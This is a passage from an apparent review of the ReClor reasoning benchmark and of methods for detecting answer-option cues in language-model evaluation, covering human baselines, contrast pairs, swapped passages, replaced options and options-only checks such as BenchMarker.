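The paper does not give the counts, but the percentages fit 24 right answers out of 42 easy questions and 39 out of 58 hard ones. On those counts, the students scored 10.1 points higher on the hard set, with a standard error of 9.8 points, so the difference could be chance. Yu and colleagues also attributed it to the small number of students, and concluded that people do about equally well on both sets.

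The data are too few to show whether people find the easy questions harder or easier than the hard ones. The 95% interval for the human gap (easy-set accuracy minus hard-set accuracy) runs from −29 to 9 points, and differences in ability between the ten students would widen it. The results do rule out a human gap near RoBERTa's 35 points, so the models' large gap did not simply reflect how difficult the questions are for people. They don't rule out a human gap as small as GPT-4o's. Measuring the human gap with a standard error of 3 points would take about 1,000 answers, or roughly one for every question in the test.

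Researchers have long used the 63.0% figure as "human performance". Xu and colleagues wrote that Logiformer, at 63.5%, was the first single model built on RoBERTa to beat it, but Yu and colleagues' own RoBERTa had scored 65.1% in 2020 after the extra training on RACE. The human score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so a half-point lead is not meaningful. Although the overall scores were close, Logiformer was 22 points ahead of the students on the easy questions and 16 points behind them on the hard ones.

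The students' scores were also not a demanding standard. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the students prepared for the exams, and they set the highest achievable score at 100% because the dataset leaves out ambiguous questions.

### Hidden answers and missing scores

ReClor's scoring server and leaderboard are on EvalAI, a site that hosts AI competitions. According to Microsoft Research's *Microsoft LReasoner leads the ReClor challenge on logical reasoning*, researchers have to use the server because the test answers are not public. Hiding the answers makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but it also keeps researchers from comparing two models question by question, which would measure the difference between them more precisely than two separate percentages do.

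Many researchers therefore use the undivided validation questions instead. Xu and colleagues compared IDOL with ChatGPT on only 30 of these questions. IDOL answered 24 correctly and ChatGPT at most 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Others submit to the server but publish only the overall score. *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models* (Jiao, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reports ChatGPT's accuracy as 56.6% on the validation questions and 61.2% on the test questions. It doesn't give separate scores for the Easy and Hard test sets, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT's accuracy differed between them.

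Published scores can also contain errors, and the sizes of the two sets help catch some of them. Huang and colleagues list a hard-set score of 45.99% for MERIt, but no whole number of correct answers to the 560 hard questions gives that percentage. The nearest possible scores are 45.89% and 46.07%, so the figure must be an average or a misprint. They also state that the split depends on BERT-base alone, but it came from five models.

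Recent papers still use ReClor, but scores on both sets for recent models are hard to find. *LFC-DA* (Li, 2025) does report both. Adding training data generated from logical formulas raised RoBERTa-large from 74.8% to 75.5% on the easy set and from 37.9% to 47.1% on the hard set. The paper describes the easy set as a test of "memory/matching" and the hard set as a test of "true reasoning", but the split does not support such a strong claim. The results also come from a single seed and a 2019 base model, so they don't show how current models perform. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes ReClor in a test of how well confidence estimates predict a model's errors, but its description of the dataset does not mention the two sets.

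Scores for the strongest models of 2026 would be useful, but the test may now be too small to measure the gap between their easy and hard scores well. GPT-4o made only 107 errors. A model with 97% accuracy would make 30, and the standard error of its log-odds difference would be about 0.37. The difference would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and none of the three smaller models fine-tuned in 2024 had a difference that large. Any mistakes in the answer key would also account for a larger share of the model's errors.

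## Testing whether a model relies on the cues when it has the passage

RoBERTa-large scored nearly as high on ReClor's easy questions when given only the options as when given the full input. But the two scores come from separately trained models, and the model given the full input may well have used the passage. To test whether a model relies on cues in the options, researchers change the passage or the options and check whether its answer changes as it should.

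### What answer-only results prove

Srikanth and Rudinger made the argument with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). Someone who learns a task from examples with the context removed has to rely on cues, but the same person may learn to do the task properly if given complete examples.

The researchers tested this on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which the label can often be guessed from the hypothesis. RoBERTa-base labelled 70% of the test items correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. The researchers then chose items that simple methods could solve and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one item, the premise described a little girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis said she was riding it in a desert, so the correct label was contradiction.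 In the new premise she rides the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before and be wrong.

RoBERTa correctly labeled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items and 75% of 300 items from a related task. A word-based classifier given both sentences scored 16% and 24%. RoBERTa therefore used the premise on most items, even though the hypotheses often revealed the old label. But the results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. RoBERTa scored only 42% on neutral items edited so that the hypothesis followed from the premise, and on some items it still predicted the old label with high confidence. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be ignoring the context.

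A good score on ReClor's hard set also does not prove that a model is reasoning, even though the filter models do badly there. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows why with a dataset that adds one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word. But each combination of two code words corresponds to a single label, so a model that sees both sentences can score 100% without understanding either.

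Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first model got wrong. In one item, the hypothesis is that a boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". Children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, so the model correctly chose contradiction. Feng and colleagues consider the noun useless to a human reader, but knowing that people smile for cameras is arguably a small piece of world knowledge.

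ReClor's filter models were not given the passages, so they could not have detected cues that depend on both passage and option, such as how many words the two share. A model may therefore use a cue to answer a question in the hard set, and it may also answer one in the easy set by reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models that write out their reasoning also beat guessing when given only the options, so it is also unclear whether they rely on cues when they have the passage.

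### Four direct tests

Each of these tests changes a question so that a model that reasons and a model that relies on option cues should respond differently.

| Test | What the builder does | A model that reasons | A model that relies on option cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pair | Writes two versions with the same options but different right answers, and gives credit only if the model gets both right | Gets both right | Picks the same option twice and never gets both right |
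| Changed passage | Edits the passage so that a distractor becomes right, and scores only the edited version | Picks the new right option | Keeps its old answer |
| Swapped passage | Puts in a passage from an unrelated question | Stops treating its old answer as supported | Keeps its old answer |
| Replaced option | Replaces the right option with "none of the others" | Rejects the other three options and picks the new one | Picks the distractor that sounds most like a right answer |

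The same edit can produce both a contrast pair and a changed passage, but scoring in pairs is stricter because the model must answer both questions correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% of edited questions right but only about 6% of pairs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* mentions a cruder test, instructing the model to avoid logical reasoning.

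### A worked contrast pair

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Bao, Gendron and colleagues, 2023) includes a ReClor question that suits this purpose. Paraphrased, its passage states that nobody without keyboarding skills can use a computer, and that nobody who can't use a computer can write essays on a word processor. The question is which option must be true.

- A: Anyone who can't write essays on a word processor has no keyboarding skills.
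- B: Anyone who can write essays on a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills.
- C: Anyone who can't write essays on a word processor can't use a computer.
- D: Anyone with some keyboarding skills can write essays on a word processor.

Let K stand for having keyboarding skills, U for being able to use a computer and W for being able to write essays on a word processor. The passage then amounts to

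W → U → K

B is W → K, which follows from the passage. A and D are two ways of stating K → W, and C is U → W. These three reverse the passage's direction and do not follow.

A builder could make C right by changing the second sentence to "anyone who can use a computer can write essays on a word processor" (U → W), but with this edit alone, the question would have two defensible answers. Readers know that word processors run on computers, so they could supply W → U themselves, combine it with the unchanged first sentence and still derive B.

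The builder therefore has to change the first sentence as well, for instance to "some people without keyboarding skills can use a computer". Those people can also write essays on a word processor, so B is now false. A and D still don't follow, because someone with keyboarding skills might be unable to use a computer for another reason, which leaves C as the only option that must be true.

Both versions have the same options, so they also have the same cues. Option B has the cautious wording ("at least some") that often marks the right answer to an inference question. A model that relies on this cue picks B both times, while a model that reasons picks B in the first version and C in the second. If a model picks B and then D, the cue doesn't explain its mistake.

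### Balanced data on argument comprehension

Niven and Kao ran the best-known experiment of this kind on their two-option task. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose the assumption that connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

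BERT's best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. With only the two assumptions as input, its best run scored 71%.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim reversed. When the reversed claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer indicates whether it is right. BERT, trained on the original questions, averaged 50.4% on the balanced test, and its best run scored 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

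They also tried to break the original 77% down into 71 points from cues in the assumptions, 4 from cues involving the reason and 2 from cues involving the claim. This part of the argument is weak because it combines the best runs from different experiments. On average, adding the reason to the assumptions lowered BERT's score from 65.6% to 60.0%.

The balanced test is much better evidence, although a model that understood the original arguments but overlooked the reversal of the claim would also keep its answers and score 50%. Reliance on cues is the more likely explanation, because BERT's average score was nearly the same with the full question (67.1%) as with the assumptions alone (65.6%).

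Balancing does not remove every cue. Models trained on balanced data again scored above chance, and Niven and Kao traced this to patterns in how claims and assumptions combine. Feng and colleagues had warned about this kind of cue.

### Contrast pairs from existing questions

Writing contrast pairs by hand is slow, so Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for them among 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense datasets. They linked two questions if the right answer to each meant nearly the same as a distractor in the other. For example, if "the rain" is right in one question and "the sun" in the other, both questions can use these two options. An algorithm then selected as many links as possible without using any question twice, which gave 410 pairs.

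Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 language models from six families. Many beat guessing on the original questions when they saw only the options. With full questions, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the original set and the contrast set. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. If no models tied, four and three of the 66 pairs of models, respectively, changed order. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that the models' ranks did not come mainly from shortcuts in the options.

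Rankings can stay the same even if every model uses cues, as long as all of them benefit about equally. The scores are hard to compare because contrast questions have two options and the originals have up to eight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cues did not determine the models' ranking, but it does not measure how much any model relied on them.

The method would probably find few pairs in ReClor. ReClor's options are long sentences about particular passages, so the right answer to one question will rarely match a distractor in another. Its questions need new passages instead.

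### Swapping the passage

A swapped passage requires no writing. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, describe the procedure for tasks that compare two texts:

1. Keep the items for which the model finds a relation between the texts, such as contradiction.
2. Replace one text with the corresponding text from a random item, so that the two are unrelated.
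3. Count how often the model changes its prediction.
4. Repeat this with five random replacements and average the results.

Models fine-tuned on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their predictions 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 47% to 82% for models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger's finding therefore does not hold equally for every dataset.

Partial-input success also does not predict which datasets have the problem. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models that saw only part of the input beat the simplest baseline by 32 to 71 points, but models trained on the full input still changed their predictions more than 95% of the time.

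Including examples from the dataset in the prompt also affected how much GPT-3 relied on the premise. It changed its MultiNLI predictions 92.9% of the time with no examples, 66.0% with one example of each label and 62.0% with three, while its accuracy rose. This resembles ReClor, where fine-tuning on the benchmark's own questions raised easy scores far more than hard ones. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset, but memorisation alone would not explain why it relied less on the premise when given more examples.

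A model can pass the test without reasoning, just by counting shared words, because two random texts have few in common. The builder also has to check that the random texts are unrelated. They were unrelated in all 50 MultiNLI items that the researchers inspected, but in only 70% of the SNLI items, so the researchers had to drop SNLI. Its captions often describe similar people, so two random captions can still contradict each other.

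A further problem is that ReClor has no "unrelated" option, so when the passage doesn't help, the best anyone can do is guess from the options. A good reasoner may therefore keep its old answer for the same reason as a model that always relies on cues. Test builders could add a fifth option stating that the passage does not settle the question, but models may favour or avoid it regardless of the passage.

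### Replacing the right option

Bao and colleagues made altered versions of the validation questions in ReClor and two editions of LogiQA. In one version they shuffled the options. In another they replaced the right option with "none of the other options is correct" and told the model that it could also answer that there was no correct answer. These are the ReClor results:

| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Right option replaced |
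|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0% | 57.3% | 19.2% |
| LReasoner | 73.2% | 71.0% | 23.2% |
| MERIt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 25.8% |

On the first edition of LogiQA, GPT-4 scored 43.2% on the original questions and 10.1% after the replacement. Bao and colleagues concluded that large language models may lack strong logical reasoning ability.

The small effect of shuffling on ReClor suggests that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the positions of the right answers. The effect of replacing the right option is harder to interpret because GPT-4's 14.5% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which a lack of reasoning cannot fully explain. GPT-4 must have avoided the new option, at least when it had to answer straight away.

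Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) suggest in *None of the Others* that a model may learn to avoid the option "none of the others" because it is common in exams but seldom right. Replacing the right answer with this option therefore removes one cue but adds another that points away from the correct choice.

They ran the same test on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, after removing unsuitable ones. Accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5. Models built for reasoning thus lost much less accuracy. On a private set of university entrance questions in English, o3-mini fell from 92% to 77%. The smaller losses on private questions suggest that memorisation contributed to the drop on MMLU.

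The test suits ReClor less well than MMLU because many ReClor questions ask which option does *most* to strengthen, weaken or explain something. If the best option is removed, the second best may become a reasonable answer. For example, removing B from the headlights question leaves C, which explains half of the puzzle. Questions about strengthening, weakening, explaining and finding the best-supported statement make up about 35% of ReClor's test set.

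LReasoner and MERIt score each option separately, so they score "none of the other options is correct" without the other three options as input. Their near-chance results therefore show little about how they answer ordinary questions.

Another of the paper's results suggests that such edits can easily create new cues. GPT-4 scored 13.1% when the options were both shuffled and replaced. The researchers then used a program to add logically equivalent restatements to the options and passage where it could, and GPT-4's score rose to 87.7%. The restatements may have helped it reason. But the right option, "none of the other options is correct", contains little the program could restate, so it may have stood out as the one with nothing added.

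A builder can check whether a model is avoiding the phrase "none of the others" by making a second copy of each question in which the phrase replaces a distractor instead of the right option. A model that avoids the phrase will do well on this copy and badly on the first, while one that checks the options will do well on both.

### Training on changed passages

Wang and colleagues used changed passages mainly for training. They used GPT-4 to rewrite passages so that a distractor became the right answer while the options stayed the same, which produced 5,075 extra questions for ReClor.

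The extra questions should weaken the cues. For example, a cautiously worded option that is right after one passage now also appears after a passage that makes it wrong, so training would reward the model less for relying on the wording and more for connecting the option with the passage. If this were the main effect, scores should rise more on the hard set than on the easy set.

| Model | Easy, without extra questions | Easy, with | Hard, without | Hard, with |
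|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 59.2% | 63.5% | 46.7% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 73.1% | 74.1% | 60.6% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B, as printed | 75.7% | 78.0% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Mistral-7B, hard scores recalculated | 75.7% | 78.0% | 60.8% | 62.9% |

The comparison leaves out another training method that the paper introduces.

Only LLaMA3-8B clearly fits the prediction, gaining 1 point on the easy set and 5 on the hard set. LLaMA2-7B gained about equally on both. As printed, Mistral-7B gained more on the easy set, but its hard scores do not match its overall scores of 67.4% and 69.6%. The hard scores in the last row are recalculated from those overall scores and the sizes of the two sets. By these figures, Mistral gained about 2 points on each set. The printed 62.9% may be in the wrong row of the paper's table.

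The gap between the two sets narrowed for one of the three models, from 12.5 to 8.6 points. The standard error of this change would be about 4 points if the errors before and after were independent, but somewhat smaller in practice because both versions of the model answered the same test questions.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of weaker cues from that of more training data. The extra questions more than doubled the training set, and Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the same number of extra questions with ordinary passages. Some cues probably survived, too. The researchers had discarded rewrites in which the new right answer was worded too absolutely, so options worded that way stayed wrong in the training data, and a model could still learn to reject them for their phrasing.

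The rewritten questions can also test models that were not trained on them. Any cue to the original right answer now points to a wrong one, so a model relying only on such cues would get almost every question wrong. When Wang and colleagues checked the quality of their questions from ReClor and LogiQA 2.0, LLaMA3-70B scored 82%, LLaMA2-70B 79% and Mixtral 74%. On a sample of 200, GPT-4o scored 93% and people scored 90%.

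These models must have used the new passages, but their scores probably overstate how well they reasoned, because the researchers kept only questions that an earlier GPT-4 answered as intended. GPT-4 also wrote each passage to support a particular option, so the passage and that option may have similar wording.

### Telling cue use from fragility

A model can fail on an altered question without relying on cues, because the new wording may have confused it or the edit may have made the problem harder. *RobustLR* (2022), a test of deductive reasoning, separates edits that change the right answer from edits that keep it. A model may be relying on a cue if it keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. If it changes its answer after an edit that should make no difference, it is fragile, unless the edit also removed a cue.

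Most of the newer studies edit problems without changing the answer. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote puzzles about logic, families, number series and directions in more obscure but equivalent forms. For example, "A is the brother of B" might become a chain of several relatives. Accuracy fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. Some edits added a lot of work, such as replacing the numbers in a series with 32-character codes. The drops show that the models are sensitive to how a problem is presented, but reveal little about whether they rely on cues in the answer options.

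Other work from 2026 finds the same inconsistency. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* that even strong models often answer logically equivalent inputs differently. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), models of every size and family adapted inconsistently to controlled changes in logical operators. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, performance changed sharply when the structure of a problem changed but its surface statistics did not, so surface cues are unlikely to explain that result.

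Reasoning for longer reduces this fragility but does not remove it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* gave models a list of comparisons, such as who is in front of whom, and asked about the two people at the ends. With medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on lists of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on an equivalent rewording. ReClor passages are far shorter than these lists, so these failures are weak evidence of how a model would handle ReClor.

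A more direct test is to move the cue without changing the right answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves one cue but leaves the error in place, so only the cue can explain a change in the model's answer. In the keyboarding question, a builder could reword B as "anyone who can write essays on a word processor cannot be entirely without keyboarding skills", which means the same but sounds less cautious. A second rewording that keeps the cautious tone would show how much rewording alone affects the model.

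The wrong answers to changed-passage questions also help separate the two. Take the questions that a model originally answered correctly. Let s be the share on which it keeps its old answer after the edit, and o the share on which it moves to one of the other two wrong options. If confusion led it to pick evenly among the three wrong options, it would keep its old answer by accident on a share of o/2. The rest,

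s − o/2

is the share of old answers that confusion does not explain. If a model keeps its old answer on 20 of 100 questions and moves to another wrong option on 10, the excess is 15.

A model that had memorised the answers or overlooked the edit would also produce an excess. ReClor's split can help distinguish option cues from memorisation, because cues should produce a larger excess on easy questions than on hard ones, while memorisation should affect both sets about equally. None of the experiments described here included this comparison.

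A builder could make this comparison on ReClor's validation questions after using new filter models to divide them into easy and hard sets. The difference between the two excesses would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the comparison could detect heavy reliance on cues but not slight reliance.

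## Checking models that were not trained on the benchmark

ReClor fine-tuned its filter models on 4,638 training questions before testing them on the answer options alone. Most large language models are now tested on benchmarks without such training, and researchers check whether a model can guess the answers by leaving the passage and question out of the prompt. The score then depends on whatever cues, knowledge and reasoning the model already has, rather than on the cues it could learn from the training questions.

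### The prompt and the baseline

The ReClor prompt in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* has three labelled parts: the context (the passage), the question, and the choices, lettered A to D. In an options-only version, the model gets only the choices and must answer with a letter.

Random guessing among four options gives a baseline of 25%, but a prompted model can favour one letter, as Llama 3.1 8B did on the exam for Ukrainian judges. Researchers therefore often use a majority baseline, the share of questions whose correct answer is the most common letter.

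Models also sometimes refuse to guess, or answer "E" when there is no E. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave such answers a score of 0.25, as if the model had guessed at random. Suppose a model gets 380 of 1,000 questions right, gets 500 wrong and gives no valid answer to the other 120. Its score is 38.0% if invalid answers count as wrong, 41.0% under the 0.25 rule and 43.2% if the researcher drops them. A report should state the rule used and the number of invalid answers.

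The prompt may include a few solved examples, each with four options and the letter of the correct one. These show the model that it should guess, but they could also reveal a cue. Twenty-five examples are too few to reveal a cue as weak as ReClor's length difference, where correct options are about 6% longer. They could reveal a strong one, though, or lead the model to use a pattern in exam writing that it has already learned. Running the check with and without examples would show how much they matter.

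### Four models in 2024

Balepur and colleagues tested four older open models: LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. They used MMLU (57 academic subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) and the harder part of ARC (school science). The prompts contained 5 examples for MMLU, 10 for HellaSwag and up to 25 for ARC.

The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and larger models tended to score higher. The largest gain over the baseline was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers.

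The researchers then tested three explanations. To check for memorization, they gave the models the question but made the options useless by replacing all four with the right answer, leaving them blank or deleting them. Only a model that remembered the right letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This test does not detect a model that remembers the text of the answer but not its letter, so it would work poorly on ReClor, where the options are shuffled.

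The second explanation was that models like or dislike individual options, whatever the others say. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They converted the replies into a score for each question:

- 1/4 if the model accepted none of the options
- 0 if it accepted some options but not the right one
- 1/k if it accepted k options, including the right one

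On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged one option at a time than when they saw all four together. The researchers concluded that models also compare the options with one another. But on HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, since a yes-or-no reply does not record how strongly a model prefers an option. A model that answers yes to the right option and one wrong option gets only half a point, even if it is much more confident in the right one.

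ReClor's filter models score each option separately, so they cannot compare options. In the keyboarding question from the previous section, options A and D both say, in different words, that anyone with keyboarding skills can write essays on a word processor. Only one option can be right, so both must be wrong, and a reader who notices this can guess between B and C without the passage. A prompted model could in principle do the same, so some of ReClor's hard questions may be guessable for such a model even though they were not for any filter model.

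### Guessing the missing question

The third explanation was that a model infers the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the plain options-only prompt. The invented questions also worked better than random questions from the same benchmark in 11 of 12 cases, so they contained some useful information.

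The researchers read 50 of LLaMA-2's correct ARC attempts and 50 of its incorrect ones. In 43 of the correct attempts, one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had invented, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions invented in the incorrect attempts matched the original's meaning. The matching questions were never word-for-word copies, which the researchers took as evidence against exact memorization.

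Recovering the question explains at most about a third of these successes (18 of 50). When the invented question was answerable but different from the original, a person who answered it scored 29.3% on average, slightly above chance. Cues, knowledge of the subject and luck could have contributed to the other successes.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* repeated the check in 2025 with 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. The prompts contained no examples and told the models to use "any strategy necessary". Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions.

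Each model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question (the paper's introduction gives 27), but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its options-only accuracy only slightly.

Having a model reason before it answers is useful for checking a full-input score. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so cues could account for most of their full-input accuracy. When they reasoned first, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it.

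The models rarely treated the task as impossible. When the researchers gave six of them a fifth option, "I don't know", on ARC and MMLU, scores changed by between −4.9 and +1.9 points and stayed far above 25%. When a more standard prompt replaced the "any strategy necessary" prompt, the smallest Gemini model's ARC score after reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers traced such drops mainly to models declining to answer, so an options-only score depends partly on how strongly the prompt encourages guessing.

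### What the reasoning traces contain

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it answers. The researchers sorted 180 options-only traces from three models on ARC by the strategies each trace contained. One researcher developed the categories. A second independently labelled 20 traces and agreed on 93% of the labels.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | An option about needing energy to survive is true in general |
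| Ruling out false options | Rabbits eat plants, so an option in which they eat mice is wrong |
| Naming a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

A sixth label covered the few traces that did not support the answer given. The researchers regard only shallow cues as a clear problem, because the other strategies use skills the questions are meant to test or more advanced ones.

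On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer. The paper also lists unsupported answers as a predictor of failure, but in its regression table the effect just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. Models may use shallow cues mainly on questions where nothing else works, so the ARC result doesn't show that the cues are useless.

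When models inferred a question in successful ARC traces, it matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% in failed traces. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. The models may succeed by working out the question, but they may instead pick an option because of its wording and then invent a question to fit it. That could also produce these differences, because a question invented to fit the right option would often resemble the real one, while one invented to fit a wrong option seldom would.

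The researchers ran three checks on whether the traces reflect how the models choose:

1. The models usually kept the answer they had given without reasoning, far more often than chance would predict.
2. GPT-5, reading only a trace, could tell which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
3. The researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

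The second check is weak evidence because a trace that argues for an option will reveal the model's choice whether or not the argument caused it. The third check used changes that are hard to overlook, such as a banana listed among scientific purposes. A model could mention such a change and still fail to mention that it prefers cautious wording. The researchers therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence".

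When the same models were given the full question, their traces also contained shallow cues, but normally after the model had solved the question, as a check on its answer. This suggests that cues mattered less once the model had the question, though the same caution about traces applies.

### Inference or memory

A model may also recover a question from its answer options because it has seen the question before. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) uses recovery as an indirect measure of memorization. The study gave 12 models the options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked for the missing question. Another model judged whether each response matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus recovered 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and the weakest model 9.3%.

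These rates are much lower than the 83% on ARC, but the ARC figure covers only successful attempts in which the model inferred a question, while the medical figures cover every question. Many of the medical questions also describe a particular patient, and the options seldom reveal those details.

The models that recovered more questions also answered more of them correctly when given the full question (correlation 0.87). Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would general ability, because a better model should be better at both answering questions and guessing what they were. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that a match can come from either memory or inference. Comparing results on old questions with results on ones published after a model's training would help separate the two, if both sets were equally easy to infer.

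Memory cannot account for most of the models' right answers on these exams. For each model, between 55.9% and 71.0% of all questions were ones it answered correctly with the full input but could not recover from the options.

### BenchMarker's stricter rule

If guessing the question is a legitimate skill, a right answer from the options alone is not enough to show that a question is faulty. In BenchMarker, the benchmark-checking tool described earlier, Balepur and colleagues therefore have GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reason from the options, choose an answer and guess the original question. A judge model compares each guess with the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if, by majority vote, the models choose the right option and the guessed question does not match.

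The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 questions, compared with 64% if it had labelled every question as free of shortcuts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of a sample of 50, so the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the annotators judged only whether two questions had the same meaning, so their labels do not confirm that a model used a cue when the questions differed.

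The effect of the rule was largest on TruthfulQA. The models answered 83% of its questions correctly from the options alone, but BenchMarker counted shortcuts in only 6%. The table lists the results for all 12 benchmarks. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the share that would count as shortcuts if all three models guessed blindly and never recovered the question. The lower figure assumes independent guesses, and the higher one assumes all three always make the same guess.

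| Benchmark | Options per question | Counted as shortcuts | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa (social situations) | 3 | 23% | 26–33% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 4 | 21% | 16–25% |
| SAT (maths questions only) | 4 | 21% | 16–25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 5 | 20% | 10–20% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 14% | 16–25% |
| SuperGPQA | up to 10 | 10% | 3–10% |
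| MMLU | 4 | 9% | 16–25% |
| ARC | 4 | 6% | 16–25% |
| TruthfulQA | varies | 6% | – |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 4% | 10–20% |
| QASC (school science) | 8 | 4% | 4–13% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 31% for HellaSwag and 12% for MMLU.)

None of the shares with a luck estimate exceeds the higher figure, so the audit alone does not show that any of these benchmarks contains shortcuts. The models' accuracy from the options is better evidence that the options contain information. A benchmark builder could also measure accuracy on only the questions that the models failed to recover, where a score above chance would suggest cues or background knowledge.

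The rule can also miss real cues, such as the negations that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA. Answers in that benchmark often restate the topic of the question, which makes the question easy to guess. If a model chose an answer because of its negation but also guessed the question correctly, BenchMarker would not count a shortcut. The opposite happens with maths, where four numbers give little hint of the question, so nearly every lucky answer counts as a shortcut. This may explain why the two maths sets rank so high.

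BenchMarker's results are also relevant to how ReClor's easy set was formed. Balepur and colleagues scored ten models on the full questions. Questions that models could answer from the options alone were much easier than the rest, as they would be if ReClor's split were applied to these benchmarks. But questions that met the stricter rule were not easier, with models averaging 73% on them and 77% on the others across the 12 benchmarks. Removing them left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Part of the gap between guessable and other questions may therefore exist because a question that a model can infer from its options also tends to be easy to answer.

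### What carries over to ReClor

BenchMarker's rule would need changes to work for ReClor, because ReClor's questions use stock wording and add little to the options. Adding the question to the options raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy by only 2.6 points, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments BERT-large and XLNet-large gained even less (1.0 and 0.5 points). If BenchMarker compared only the questions, it could report no shortcut for a model that had guessed the question type but nothing about the argument.

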